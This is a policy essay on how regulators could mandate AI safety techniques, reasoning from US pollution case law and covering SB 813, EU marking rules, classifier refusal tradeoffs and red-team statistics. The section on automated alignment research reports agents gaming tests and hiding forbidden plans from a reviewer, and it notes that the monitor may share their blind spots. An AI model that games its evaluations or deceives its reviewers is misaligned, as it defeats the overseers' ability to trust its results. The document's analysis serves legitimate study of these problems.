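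*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes letting agencies start a formal standard-setting process and require companies to meet the resulting standards. The agencies could begin with practices that companies have already committed to and turn some of them into minimum requirements. This would use the industry's knowledge without giving it a veto. It would work less well if companies responded by making fewer commitments for the agencies to draw on.

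### Verifiers that propose their own tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It creates a category of private inspectors called "independent verification organizations". The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

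Legislators had earlier planned something more like the Seville process. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June version would have created a state commission to publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and an "advanced safety standard" identifying systems that went well beyond the minimum and reflected emerging best practices. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI, from health care to finance. TechNet, a technology trade association, also objected, fearing that states would adopt conflicting ideas of best practice and citing similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

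The final law contains neither the commission nor the advanced standard. Instead, an organisation applying to be a verifier must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency then considers whether the applicant can assess risks, has competent staff and is independent of the companies it inspects. A verifier may charge a developer the market rate, but its fee must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups may help with the problem Ball identified because the state would bring the competitors together, but the law contains no antitrust exemption.

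The state will therefore approve the testers, and the testers will largely decide what counts as a good result. Suppose one verifier asks each dangerous question once and finds that a model succeeds at 8% of the tasks. Another fine-tunes the model first, asks each question repeatedly, and finds 20%. Both have competent staff and no conflicts of interest. A developer that wants a favourable report will hire the first. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because the developer can learn about each verifier's methods before it chooses. Verifiers must send summaries of their methods to the agency and the legislature every year, so officials will at least be able to see the difference.

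The law is entirely voluntary for developers. They don't have to hire a verifier before releasing a model, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make them liable. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Courts may have trouble with that phrase, because the agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for verifiers but doesn't have to say which of them a safe model should meet.

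The Alliance for Secure AI supported the June version because the commission would set the standards and independent auditors would apply them. That argument doesn't apply to the final law, which lets the same organisation do both.

### Should private bodies compete to set the standard?

Ball would see the competition between verifiers as an advantage. In his proposal, the government authorises several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and developers choose whether to join one. He argues that ordinary regulation would adapt too slowly to AI and that nobody yet knows which approach works best, so it makes sense to try several. He was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

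His plan offers developers a much larger reward than California's SB 813 does. A developer that meets its private body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. If it otherwise expected to pay $5 million a year in these lawsuits, it would gain from joining even if the filter cost $2 million and inspections cost $1 million. Under SB 813, an audit is only one piece of evidence. If a good audit reduced the developer's expected damages by a fifth, it would save $1 million, which is less than the cost of the filter, so the developer would not buy the filter just to get a good audit.

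But a larger reward also makes a lenient verifier more attractive. If one private body required the filter and another granted the same legal protection without it, the developer could save $2 million by choosing the second. The public would be worse off than with no scheme, because victims would have lost their right to sue and the developer would not have installed the filter. Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom" and expects the government to supervise the private bodies. To supervise them well, officials would need some idea of what an adequate standard is, but private governance was supposed to supply that knowledge.

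There is still a reasonable case for private expertise. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and a government that fixed one test now could easily choose a bad one. They recommend using the industry's knowledge but having independent people verify its claims. In the filter example, the developers would supply the technique and the test results, and an outsider would repeat the test. This does not settle who decides that 1% is good enough, or that a company at 8% has to change.

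California's agency could influence that decision through its criteria for verifiers. For example, it could approve only verifiers whose testers try at least as hard as a determined criminal would, which is roughly the standard for signatories in the EU's Code. Any developer that hired a verifier would then face a demanding test, but hiring one would be voluntary.

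## How much proof a technique needs before it can be required

Whoever identifies the best technique also has to decide how much evidence justifies requiring everyone else to use it. The evidence for the training-data filter is one company's test of one model, and a rival could reasonably refuse to spend $2 million on that basis. But a regulator that waited until every developer had confirmed the result would never require anything new. American courts have dealt with this conflict since the early 1970s, when manufacturers and power companies began to challenge pollution limits based on equipment that few plants had tried.

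### The meaning of "adequately demonstrated"

Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set emission limits for new plants. Each limit must reflect what a plant can achieve with the best system of emission reduction that the head of the EPA, taking cost into account, "determines has been adequately demonstrated". This phrase was a compromise in Congress. The Senate's report on its bill did not require a technology to be "in actual routine use somewhere", while the House report excluded anything "purely theoretical or experimental". The courts were left to decide how much proof between these two extremes was enough.

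In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement companies challenged an EPA rule that limited dust from new kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. They argued that the EPA could not call the limit demonstrated unless existing plants could meet it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed because section 111 concerns plants that nobody has built yet. The EPA may therefore project what new plants will be able to do, as long as the projection is reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry. It has more room to assume progress when a rule takes effect years later than when it applies immediately, as the cement rule did.

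The EPA still lost, because of how it had handled its data. It had relied on tests at two kilns but did not give the companies the full details until April 1972, four months after it adopted the limit. Ralph Striker, an engineer, analysed the first test for one of the companies. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton, well within the limit, but Striker calculated about 0.404, well above it. The agency put his analysis in the file without answering it, and its lawyers told the court that the tests had not been the main basis for the limit. The court sent the rule back, holding that the EPA must disclose the data behind a rule and respond to criticism that could change the result. After the EPA did so, the same court upheld the limits in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

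An AI regulator would find this duty of disclosure hard to meet. To check the drop from 8% to 1%, a rival's engineer would need the dangerous questions and the model's answers, which the regulator could hardly publish. The regulator could let a few outside experts examine them in confidence, but then most of the companies required to pay for the filter would have to trust those experts.

Later in 1973, the D.C. Circuit held in *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* that the EPA must show two separate things. The first is that the system works, meaning that it is reasonably reliable and efficient and does not impose exorbitant costs on the firm or do excessive harm to the environment. The second is that plants using the system can meet the limit, though they need not do so routinely yet. For AI, a regulator would have to show that the filter works and that other developers could get down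 to 1% with it.

The case concerned sulphuric acid plants, which the EPA had limited to 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid. The agency relied on a process that was common in Europe but used at only one American plant when it ran its tests. The agency had three sets of results.

| Evidence | Pounds per ton | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| EPA tests at the American plant | Under 2.0 | Minimal value, because the plant was running at about 52% of capacity |
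| Published reports on three European plants | Average under 3.0 | Little value, because the reports did not state how hard the plants were running |
| The American company's own tests near full capacity | 2.7, 3.5 and 4.0 on three occasions, and about 4.6 on average over 19 readings | Enough to uphold the limit |

The court gave the least weight to the most impressive results, because the EPA could not show that they came from normal working conditions. It did not object to evidence from foreign plants as such. It accepted a limit that the American plant did not meet on average, because the plant had met it three times and Congress wanted new plants controlled as far as practicable.

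For plants that make acid from recycled waste, the EPA had results from a single American plant with a different control system. That plant stayed well within the limit while running at close to full capacity, and the court considered this adequate proof that other plants could meet the limit. But the system also produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid, or about 18 tons a day at a large plant. The EPA had given little thought to where this waste would go, so the court told it to reconsider.

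### Sulphur scrubbers

The longest argument about proof concerned scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, usually with a slurry of lime or limestone. The EPA's first limit, in 1971, did not strictly require a scrubber, because a plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal. Power companies challenged the limit in the Essex case. The EPA's tests showed that an existing scrubber fell just short of the limit, but the D.C. Circuit still found it achievable, relying also on prototype tests and on manufacturers' guarantees for plants under construction. As with the acid plants, the court sent the rule back because the EPA had not properly considered the waste, in this case large amounts of sludge.

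Scrubbers improved as companies and researchers gained experience with them. The magazine Resources reported in the mid-1970s that four years of research, including experiments at full-scale plants, had made scrubbers dramatically more reliable. Record prices for low-sulphur coal in the eastern United States had also made them a better investment.

In 1979 the EPA went further and required new plants burning high-sulphur coal to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. It calculated that their scrubbers would need to achieve a long-term median of 92% removal. The power companies objected that no commercial lime or limestone scrubber had sustained that level, and the EPA conceded this. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the evidence in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981).

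Only two lime scrubbers had produced relevant data on high-sulphur coal. One, at the Conesville plant in Ohio, achieved a median sulphur removal rate of 88.8%, but only during the 15% of a six-month test when it wasn't malfunctioning. The other achieved 88.6% at a 10-megawatt pilot plant. The EPA had seen results above 92% elsewhere, including in Japan, but those scrubbers either used more reactive chemicals or cleaned the exhaust from low-sulphur coal, which is easier to clean.

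The EPA's lawyer argued that 92% was an intermediate figure among all these results. The power companies replied that, by the same logic, if one baseball star was batting .400 and another .302 on a particular Sunday, every future player could be expected to bat .350. The judges agreed that the EPA could not choose a middle figure from the results of unlike systems.

The judges upheld the limit anyway, because the EPA also had engineering reports that explained in detail which design changes would make new scrubbers work better. In short tests, one of those changes, adding reactive chemicals to the lime, had raised removal above 92%. Nine of the 12 manufacturers in a survey routinely guaranteed 90%, though the judges would not have relied on that alone. They called the Clean Air Act "technology-forcing", meaning it can require more than existing equipment achieves. But the EPA needed substantial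 evidence that the improvements were feasible and would deliver the required performance.

Even with these improvements, the EPA did not expect scrubbers alone to remove 90% of the sulphur in every 30-day period. After allowing for variation, it expected them to remove 86–89%, with other methods, mainly washing the coal before burning it, making up the difference. If washing removes 29 of every 100 units of sulphur, and a scrubber removes 86% of the remaining 71, about 10 are left, so the two together remove about 90%.

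Conesville shows that the power companies had good reason to worry about reliability. But better data was lacking partly because of the old rule. The court noted that few plants had tried to achieve more than 90% removal from high-sulphur coal because few had needed to. If the EPA had waited for a plant to prove that this level of removal was possible, it might have waited a long time.

The two university replications of the training-data filter, done on $50,000 models, resemble the pilot plant. Under the approach in *Costle*, they could support a requirement if researchers could explain why the filter should also work on a $100 million model. The scrubber makers also guaranteed their equipment, which was useful evidence. An AI regulator would not have such guarantees for a filter that a developer builds for its own use, because the developer has no customer to give one to.

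### Carbon capture

The same phrase, "adequately demonstrated", is now central to a dispute over carbon capture, the process of separating carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that it can be stored underground. In 2024 the EPA found that plants could capture 90% of their carbon dioxide, and used that figure to set limits for coal plants intended to run long-term and for new gas plants that run most of the time. The plants would have had until January 2032 to comply.

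Opponents repeated the power companies' old argument. In comments to the EPA, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) wrote on behalf of several states that nobody had yet adequately demonstrated the technology and that its cost was unreasonable. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that 90% capture had not been shown to work widely enough. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), maintained that the original finding was correct and accused the EPA of inventing a new standard of proof to reverse it. They added that the EPA's proposal did not question whether companies could transport and store the gas. The California Attorney General also defended the 2024 findings on performance and cost.

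The EPA reversed its position in September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026), the agency now finds that 90% carbon capture is not adequately demonstrated, costs too much and depends on infrastructure unlikely to be ready by 2032. In its summary, the EPA (2026) estimates the repeal will save up to $310 billion.

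The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November 2026. Environmental groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit within hours of publication, and 21 states and several cities followed on 1 October, as Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions* reported. The court had not ruled on the merits by 3 November, according to *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026). An older rule, from 2015, still requires new coal plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide. The EPA has proposed to repeal that too, arguing that Congress never authorised the agency to regulate power plants for the sake of the global climate.

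The scrubber cases give defenders of the 2024 rule some support because they allow the EPA to require more than plants currently achieve, and the rule's eight-year lead time is generous compared with the cement rule's. But a power company could install a scrubber by itself. To comply with the carbon rule, it would need a pipeline and a storage site as well as a capture unit, and other companies might have to build them and other officials might have to approve them. A capture unit that works perfectly at one plant is weak evidence that the pipelines and storage sites will be ready on time.

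The outcome may also depend on how closely judges review the agency's finding. In the Essex case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the EPA had reasoned properly from the evidence, not whether the court would have reached the same conclusion. According to the National Law Review, agencies still receive some deference on technical facts, even though the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. A court might therefore have upheld the 2024 finding and might also uphold its reversal. A company deciding whether to invest in carbon capture can't count on the technology remaining "demonstrated" after an election.

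### Who bears the cost of a mistake

A regulator who is unsure whether a technique works risks either requiring a useless one or waiting for proof while firms go without an effective one. On the figures used earlier, requiring a useless filter wastes $2 million per developer. If the filter works and the regulator waits, the developer saves $2 million, but other people bear an expected $10 million of damage.

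Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the filter works on full-scale models. Requiring it has an expected benefit of $4 million and costs $2 million, so it is worth requiring. Any chance above 20% would justify it. But if the regulator must first show that the filter probably works, 40% isn't enough, and the public bears the risk. If developers must instead show that it probably doesn't work, they will have to install it unless they find better evidence against it.

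The calculation leaves out some of the harm from requiring the filter too early. If the filter doesn't work, customers and officials may still trust a model more because it has one, and the developer may spend less on measures that would have worked. A useless requirement can also harm bystanders, as a scrubber would if it produced tons of sludge without cleaning the air. A mistake about the filter is fairly easy to correct, though, because developers could leave it out of their next model, whereas a power company can't recover the money it spent on an unnecessary scrubber.

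The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. Only a few companies could compare full-scale models with and without the filter, and they have a financial reason not to if the regulator has to prove that it works. Requiring companies to prove that the filter doesn't work gives them a reason to run the comparison, although a small developer might be unable to afford the experiment even if it was right about the filter.

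The Clean Air Act provides a way to gather evidence about a new technique without requiring everyone to use it. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Costle*, the EPA may exempt a plant from the normal limit so that the plant can try an innovative system. The system must be expected to achieve either lower emissions or equal emissions at a lower cost. An AI regulator could offer one developer a similar exemption and require it to share the results.

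### Offshore drilling and rare disasters

Power plants emit pollution every day, so engineers can measure whether a scrubber works. Equipment that prevents disasters is harder to judge because it is rarely needed. The nearest precedent for AI is therefore American offshore drilling law. Since 1978, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act has required the "best available and safest technologies" wherever equipment failure would have a significant effect on safety, health or the environment. The technologies must be economically feasible, and the government can make an exception if the extra benefits are clearly insufficient to justify the extra costs. Because the benefits must be "clearly" insufficient, doubtful cases should be decided in favour of safety.

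In practice, the duty had much less effect than its wording suggests. The Minerals Management Service, the regulator before 2010, stated in its regulations that it generally considered compliance with its own rules to be use of the best available and safest technology. It could demand more in particular cases. But an oil company that followed the existing rules did not normally have to look for anything safer, even as technology improved, and the regulator did not have to compare one device with another.

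On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The last line of defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed with blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. It failed, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. Investigators found that the pipe had buckled and moved off-centre, so the blades could not cut it cleanly.

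The accident shows that test conditions matter even more for emergency equipment than they did for the half-empty acid plant, though it doesn't prove that a more active regulator would have found a better preventer in time. A preventer that always cuts a centred pipe might still fail in a real blowout, when the pipe is likely to be under great strain. Engineers can test for this by putting a bent pipe in a test rig, without waiting for more disasters. For rare accidents, a regulator can therefore ask for proof that the equipment works in the worst plausible conditions, rather than proof that accidents have become less common.

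### What a test without failures proves

An AI developer might offer similar proof by attacking its own safeguard many times and reporting that it never failed. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the safeguard has the same chance p of failing each time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

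(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To support a claim that its safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. If a specialist took ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 25 people a year. Software could check the answers much faster, but then someone would have to show that the software almost never missed a failure.

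Good safeguards can also fail this test. A safeguard with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 attempts without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a safeguard needs a true failure rate of about one in 2.8 million. If a single failure occurs, the developer needs about 474,000 attempts in total to support the same claim.

With so much testing required, the side with the burden of proof can lose for that reason alone. After 500 attempts without a failure, the developer can't show that its safeguard meets the target, because the true failure rate could be as high as one in 167. The regulator can't show that the safeguard misses the target either, because nobody has seen it fail.

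Even 300,000 attempts may be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because they may not be independent. A developer might write 300 dangerous questions and have software reword each one 1,000 times. If the safeguard responds the same way to every version of a question, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

Deliberate attacks cause a more serious problem. People search for ways around AI safeguards, which doesn't happen with equipment such as sulphur dioxide scrubbers. If a safeguard fails on one wording in a million, a test of 300,000 randomly chosen wordings has about a 74% chance of finding no failures. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, he can reuse it and post it online for others. The failure rate for those users is then close to 100%, even though the developer's estimate of one in a million was correct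 for randomly chosen wordings.

For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to measure how much effort an attack takes than how often the safeguard fails. A regulator could require that five skilled testers, each working for 40 hours, fail to get past the safeguard. The result would support a claim about attackers with similar skills and time, but would not give a failure rate. It would also cover only the methods those testers knew or could invent, so an attack published the following week might defeat the safeguard at once.

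## AI safety techniques whose effectiveness is disputed

Regulators who apply a best-technique duty to AI have to choose among techniques whose effectiveness specialists still dispute, such as safeguards against dangerous biological requests, hidden marks on AI-generated content, and training methods that AI agents have recently discovered. EU law already requires the marks, so a technique can become compulsory before specialists agree on how well it works.

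### Safeguards against dangerous biological requests

A developer can try to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon in several ways. It can filter the training data, as in the running example. It can train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or try to delete a particular skill from it, which researchers call "unlearning". It can also run classifiers, separate programs that read each request and answer and block any that look dangerous, like the output monitor in the earlier example. Testers have defeated safeguards of this kind, so no developer can treat one as a complete barrier.

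Experts were divided about classifiers in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, who themselves called for empirical evidence of what such measures achieve.

For a classifier, that evidence has to cover both the dangerous questions it allows and the harmless ones it blocks. A classifier that blocked every biology question would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless to students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of which are dangerous, and the developer can choose between two classifier settings.

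| Setting | Dangerous questions stopped | Harmless questions refused | Harmless refusals per dangerous question stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Strict | 99 | 30,000 | 303 |

The lenient setting wrongly refuses only 0.5% of harmless questions, but because dangerous questions are so rare, about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. The strict setting stops four more dangerous questions but wrongly refuses 25,000 more harmless ones, or 6,250 for each additional dangerous question stopped. A regulator can defend either setting, depending on how much harm answering those four questions could cause. Unregulated developers have a reason to choose the lenient one, because customers who are refused may switch to a rival.

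A classifier also uses computing power on every request while the model is on sale, whereas a training-data filter costs money once per model. If a developer spends $300 million a year running its model and the classifier adds 5%, the classifier costs $15 million a year, compared with a one-time $2 million for the filter. The developer could save most of this by using a small classifier to screen every request and sending only the most suspicious 2% to a large one. If the small classifier adds 0.5% to running costs and the large one would add 25% if it screened every request, the total is 0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%, or $3 million a year. But any dangerous question that the small classifier misses would never reach the large one.

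EU law already requires similar safeguards against a different harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built for that purpose, and that a provider also may not sell a general image tool if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. The recitals describe adequate safeguards as ones that reflect the state of the art and demonstrably work. Their examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

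A regulator could word a rule on biological requests in the same way today and leave each provider to prove that its safeguards work. Setting a single success rate for all providers would be harder. An official can usually recognise a banned image, but only a specialist can judge whether a biological answer would help an attacker, and specialists may disagree. Until they agree on a set of dangerous questions, a developer that reports a 95% success rate may have used an easier test than one that reports 80%.

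### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state-of-the-art standard is the same low one that applies to high-risk systems. Unlike the strict clause in German nuclear law, Article 50(2) allows a provider to sell a system whose marks are easily lost if nobody can make better ones at a reasonable cost.

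Six independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026; the "marking code" here) as guidance on this duty. For most content, it requires signatories to apply two marks. One is metadata, a digitally signed note in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated. The signature lets readers detect tampering. The other is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content that software can find but people don't notice. Signatories may add a record of what their system has produced, but cannot rely on it alone.

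The experts chose two marks because they thought no single technique meets all four legal requirements, at least for content that people share online. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, agrees. Signed metadata is strong evidence of where a file came from, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but it may be harder to read with certainty.

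Plain text is the most difficult case because it has nowhere to store metadata. The marking code therefore accepts a watermark alone, and requires none for very short texts. In a simple text watermark, the developer secretly divides the vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly more likely to use words from one half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its words from that half and marked text perhaps 60%, a difference that is hard to detect in a short text.

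- In 50 words, the marked text contains about 30 preferred words instead of 25. About one unmarked text in ten reaches 30 by chance.
- In 1,000 words, it contains about 600 instead of 500. An unmarked text practically never reaches 600.
- If someone rewrites the 1,000 words until only 530 preferred ones remain, about 3% of unmarked texts would look just as suspicious.

A teacher who relied on the detector in the last case would risk accusing innocent students. The marking code allows signatories to restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results may mislead other people.

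Signatories must test whether their marks survive ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, translation, or printing and scanning. They must also test whether the marks resist deliberate removal or forgery. The experts required "low error rates" but set no figure, and they assessed existing techniques without numbers too. They considered text watermarks less reliable than other marks, and thought that forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content, were too immature to meet the legal requirements. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each signatory may use its own tests. If one company cropped a tenth of each image and another cropped half, a regulator couldn't tell from their results which had the better watermark.

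Some critics also claim that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts reject this, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Providers who sign must offer their detectors free of charge, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if its detector is expensive to run.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect only on 27 July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the extra time covered only the marking duty, so people who publish deepfakes, for example, had to disclose them from August. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. At present, a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn.

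Article 50(2) requires only that content be marked and detectable. The voluntary marking code, which the European Commission and the AI Board have approved, requires signatories to combine two marks, or to use a single technique if they can prove that it performs at least as well. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission. Other companies must show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities judge them individually.

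### Training methods that AI agents discovered

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. The three did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose model Claude powered the agents. Another version (2026) drops "reliably" from its more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

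| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it has internally represented as false |
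| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and had another AI system check its code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics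 or ability to follow instructions.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The training-data filter in the running example raises the share of dangerous tasks the model fails from 92% to 99%, so it closes (99 − 92) / (100 − 92) = 87.5% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which discouraged them from doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of only √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%.

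Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never optimised for. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they nearly always did better than no training. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for only one test, their improvements did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

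### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees at the reported $4 an hour per agent, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

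The comparison is biased towards the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' reported score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 worthless methods were each measured with a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best would still appear to close about 13% of the gap. The results on unseen tests show that the agents' gains were not all due to luck, but the size of their lead over the humans remains uncertain.

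Anthropic's headline figures for deception overstate the agents' lead over the human researchers. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but the 20% is an average across proposals from six researchers. Anthropic also states that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller difference and a fairer one to quote.

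A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none became a reported method. The monitor was the same Claude model that powered the agents, so it may overlook the same problems they do.

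*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that if agents keep improving their work until reviewers approve it, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with similar training may also make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using fixed tests instead of a reviewer's opinion. But many of the most serious risks have no such test, and someone still has to decide whether a good test result means that a model will behave well in use.

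### When a regulator could require the new methods

The closest the agents came to a commercial system was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some safety training. A weaker Claude model spent 60 hours preparing about 2,400 training examples for it and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full safety training. This is impressive for so few examples, but in this experiment the agent optimised for the same simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used to measure the result, so the score is weaker evidence than the unseen tests on small models.

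The methods could count as published without anyone outside Anthropic confirming any of this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported similar success with an earlier agent, but the work came from the same fellowship programme, so it isn't an independent replication. Chen and colleagues have released their code, which gives rivals access they would not have to a secret filter.

A useful replication would test one method, chosen before anyone saw the results, so that nobody could pick whichever of 150 methods scored best by chance. Two or three developers would each train a full-size model with and without it. An outside tester would compare the models on questions that neither the agents nor the developers had seen, and check how often each model refused harmless requests. Chen and colleagues checked only a few general abilities, so a method could have damaged a model's programming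 or medical knowledge without their noticing.

The tester would need to repeat the comparison after the developers had finished training the model. Commercial models often go through long periods of reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through this training. If a method closed 80% of the gap at first but only 10% afterwards, a regulator that had required it because of the first figure would have mandated a method with little effect on the finished model.

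A regulator would also have to define the requirement. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that researchers had already published. If the replication succeeded, a rule could require that approach or something equally good. Alternatively, the rule could require developers to run an automated search before every release and use the best method it found. This would help when a method works on one model but not the next, but it would make the choice of tests more important, because the agents would improve whatever the tests measured.

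### Requiring several measures at once

A regulator can require several techniques when nobody can show that one is enough. The marking code asks its signatories to combine techniques, and Uuk and colleagues recommend multi-layered mitigation for AI risks in general. If the training-data filter leaves a model able to complete 1% of dangerous tasks and a classifier stops 90% of harmful answers, the two together would reduce the success rate to 0.1%, for the cost of both.

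That calculation assumes that the two techniques fail independently, which is often untrue. The tasks that remain after filtering might be those whose danger is hard to recognise, so the classifier might stop only half of them. The success rate would then be 0.5%, five times the estimate.

Image marks can also fail together. Suppose the metadata survives in 50% of shared images and the watermark in 90%. If the losses were unrelated, only 5% of images would lose both marks. But a process that destroys the watermark, such as photographing a screen, usually also creates a new file without the metadata. Nearly 10% of images might then lose both, about as many as would lose the watermark alone. The metadata would still be useful because a signature can prove where an image came from, but it would identify few images that the watermark missed.

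A combination can therefore cost twice as much without adding much protection. Removing a layer from the law can also be difficult because nobody has measured what each layer contributes. The marking code handles this problem fairly well because it assesses the marks together and allows a provider to drop one by proving that another is sufficient. That exemption is useful only with a trustworthy test, and the experts conceded that recognised benchmarks do not yet exist.

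### Requiring a safety case

Instead of prescribing techniques, a regulator could ask the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. They emphasise that the argument must be about the outcome. A developer could satisfy many best-technique duties by showing that it tested the model with state-of-the-art methods, but in a safety case it must also explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

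In one illustration of a safety case, the developer sets the objective of keeping the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. It then argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and supports each claim with tests and expert opinion. It also specifies the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model. If the developer later made the model available for download, it would need a new safety case. An independent reviewer examines the argument and assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer has shown otherwise.

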